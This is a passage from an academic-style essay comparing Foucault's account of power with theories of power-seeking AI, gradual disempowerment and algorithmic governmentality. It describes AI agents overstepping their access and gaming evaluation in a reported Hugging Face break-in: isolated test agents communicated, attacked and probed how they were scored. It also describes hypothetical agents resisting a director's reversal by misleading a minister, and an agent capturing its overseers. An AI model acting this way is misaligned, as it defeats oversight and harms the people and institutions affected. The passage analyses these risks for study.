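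People can lose control only if they had it, and Foucault's histories give little reason to think they did. His patients and prisoners did not control the hospital or the prison, nor did the claimants control the benefits office. The phrase "human influence" also obscures differences between people, since a mine owner in 1900 had a great deal of influence and a miner very little. Kulveit and colleagues do not claim that present institutions satisfy people completely, and they leave open whether those institutions are just. Their argument requires only that people would have less influence than before. The mine owner needed the miners to turn up, which made a strike possible, but an owner with robots would not need them. Foucault's theory can accommodate this, since he thought that the weaker side in a power relation can often turn it around. He would still be right to ask whose influence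 is falling. A measure such as AI's share of national income does not show this, so researchers would have to break it down by group.

Foucault also has no account of machines with goals. The aims in his strategies come from people, such as doctors and parents. If AI agents negotiate contracts and plan for months, some of the aims in the network will be theirs. His idea of an apparatus can include them, since it already covers buildings and devices as well as staff. But it doesn't help predict whether an agent will resist being switched off, and Tarsney's mathematics is better for that, despite its limits. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes a case that neither Foucault nor Kulveit and colleagues discuss, and whose cause an account of the network would miss. A single agent with the correctly specified aim of promoting human welfare could bring about the same loss of human control without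 any competition, because capturing the people who can overrule it would set that aim back so little.

The objection with the most practical weight is that a few companies hold much of the power. Jedlička lists seven American corporations, including Microsoft, Alphabet and Nvidia, which together with a handful of others control leading AI research. Veitch cites Paul Nemitz, an adviser to the European Commission, who points out that these companies can move across borders while regulators are small and tied to one territory. Governments also buy from these companies and would rather not disclose what they buy. If a dozen boards make the decisions, describing power as having no central agent seems to benefit those boards.

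Kulveit and colleagues reply, in effect, that a company that held back would lose to one that did not, and that decisions may in time become too fast and complex for owners to follow. Competition does limit what one board can do alone. But the boards have read about the danger, unlike the police officer in the urn model, who does not know that he is contributing to a feedback loop. They can also ask for rules that bind their rivals, or lobby against such rules. As with Robodebt, one can accept the Foucauldian description and still blame particular people for what they could have prevented.

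### A benefits office in stages

The imaginary benefits office can show how the two accounts diverge. At first, its model ranks claimants and 20 investigators check the 1,000 it flags. Each investigator has 50 cases and 250 working days, or five days per case. Next, AI agents read the bank statements and draft the decisions. The office keeps two investigators, who have half a day per case and sign almost everything. Finally, the agents also write to claimants and answer their appeals, and many claimants have an AI agent reply for them. A human still confirms each decision, as the law requires.

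Each step saved money and had the minister's approval. But the office has lost staff, and no one who remains has ever conducted an investigation from beginning to end. Its training data used to record investigators' conclusions and now mostly records the agents' conclusions, so next year's model will learn from its predecessor.

Now suppose the director wants to return to the first stage. If the agents have learned to reduce recorded overpayments over many years, they might expect human investigators to do worse and try to prevent the change, perhaps by telling the minister that it would be illegal. Agents whose only goal is to decide today's claim correctly would have little reason to seek power in this way. If the agents hand over every file as soon as the director asks, but no one knows how to use the files and the ministry has spent the investigators' salaries on something else, the office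 is an example of gradual disempowerment. To prevent that, the office would have needed to keep some investigators in practice, which an auditor would have considered a waste of money, and better-behaved agents would not have helped.

This office has not permanently disempowered anybody by the definition in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, because a parliament could pay to train new investigators. Parliament could not do so easily if the same thing had happened to the tax office, the courts and the ministries, and if voters could no longer make parliament care. Most of the uncertainty in the thesis is about whether the problem would spread from one office to all of them.

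### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. That August, METR, which evaluates AI systems, published a brief independent investigation. It reported that many agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated with one another and joined the attack. METR judged that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

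The agents gained access that nobody had given them, as a means to another goal, as one would expect from the power-seeking argument. But that goal was apparently narrow, and nothing in METR's finding suggests that the agents wanted lasting control over people or institutions. The finding therefore supports the argument's first premise but not its conclusion. It is also relevant to the possibility that Bales set aside, because many agents with a limited aim together did something nobody had assigned them.

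The gradual disempowerment thesis concerns institutions that slowly stop needing people, so it is a bad fit for a break-in that took place over a few days. Still, companies that feel they must keep pace with rivals may well test agents under weaker safeguards than they would otherwise choose.

Foucault's account of the examination seems a closer match, because the agents being tested tried to find out how they were scored. Drivers who study how a platform rates them do much the same, but they have an income to protect and can object to the rating itself. METR's finding is compatible with agents that simply pursued a higher score, as their training had rewarded them for doing, and it gives no reason to call the attack counter-conduct.

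### The three accounts compared

The table sets power-seeking AI and gradual disempowerment beside Rouvroy and Berns's algorithmic governmentality.

| | Power-seeking AI | Gradual disempowerment | Algorithmic governmentality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holder of power | An AI system, or several that cooperate | No single holder; companies and states that use AI, and perhaps later the AI systems themselves | The organisations that build and use profiles, with nobody directing the whole |
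| Mechanism | The system gathers resources and removes threats because this helps with almost any goal | AI replaces human work and judgement, and institutions lose their reasons to serve people | Organisations predict behaviour from correlations and change people's surroundings before they act |
| Evidence so far | Theorems that rest on strong assumptions; incidents such as the Hugging Face break-in, in which agents seem to have had a narrow aim | Comparisons with oil states and other history; early research on chatbot use; no fall in the long-run US labour share in the figures that Kulveit and colleagues cite | Many scoring systems in use, some of which courts have examined; little evidence on whether people lose occasions to become subjects |
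| Remedy | Train systems towards safer goals, test them, restrict their access, and keep the ability to shut them down | Measure human influence, keep people practised in important decisions, tax AI revenue, and coordinate between countries | Disclose targets and thresholds, give people explanations and a right to contest decisions, and let organisations sue on their behalf |
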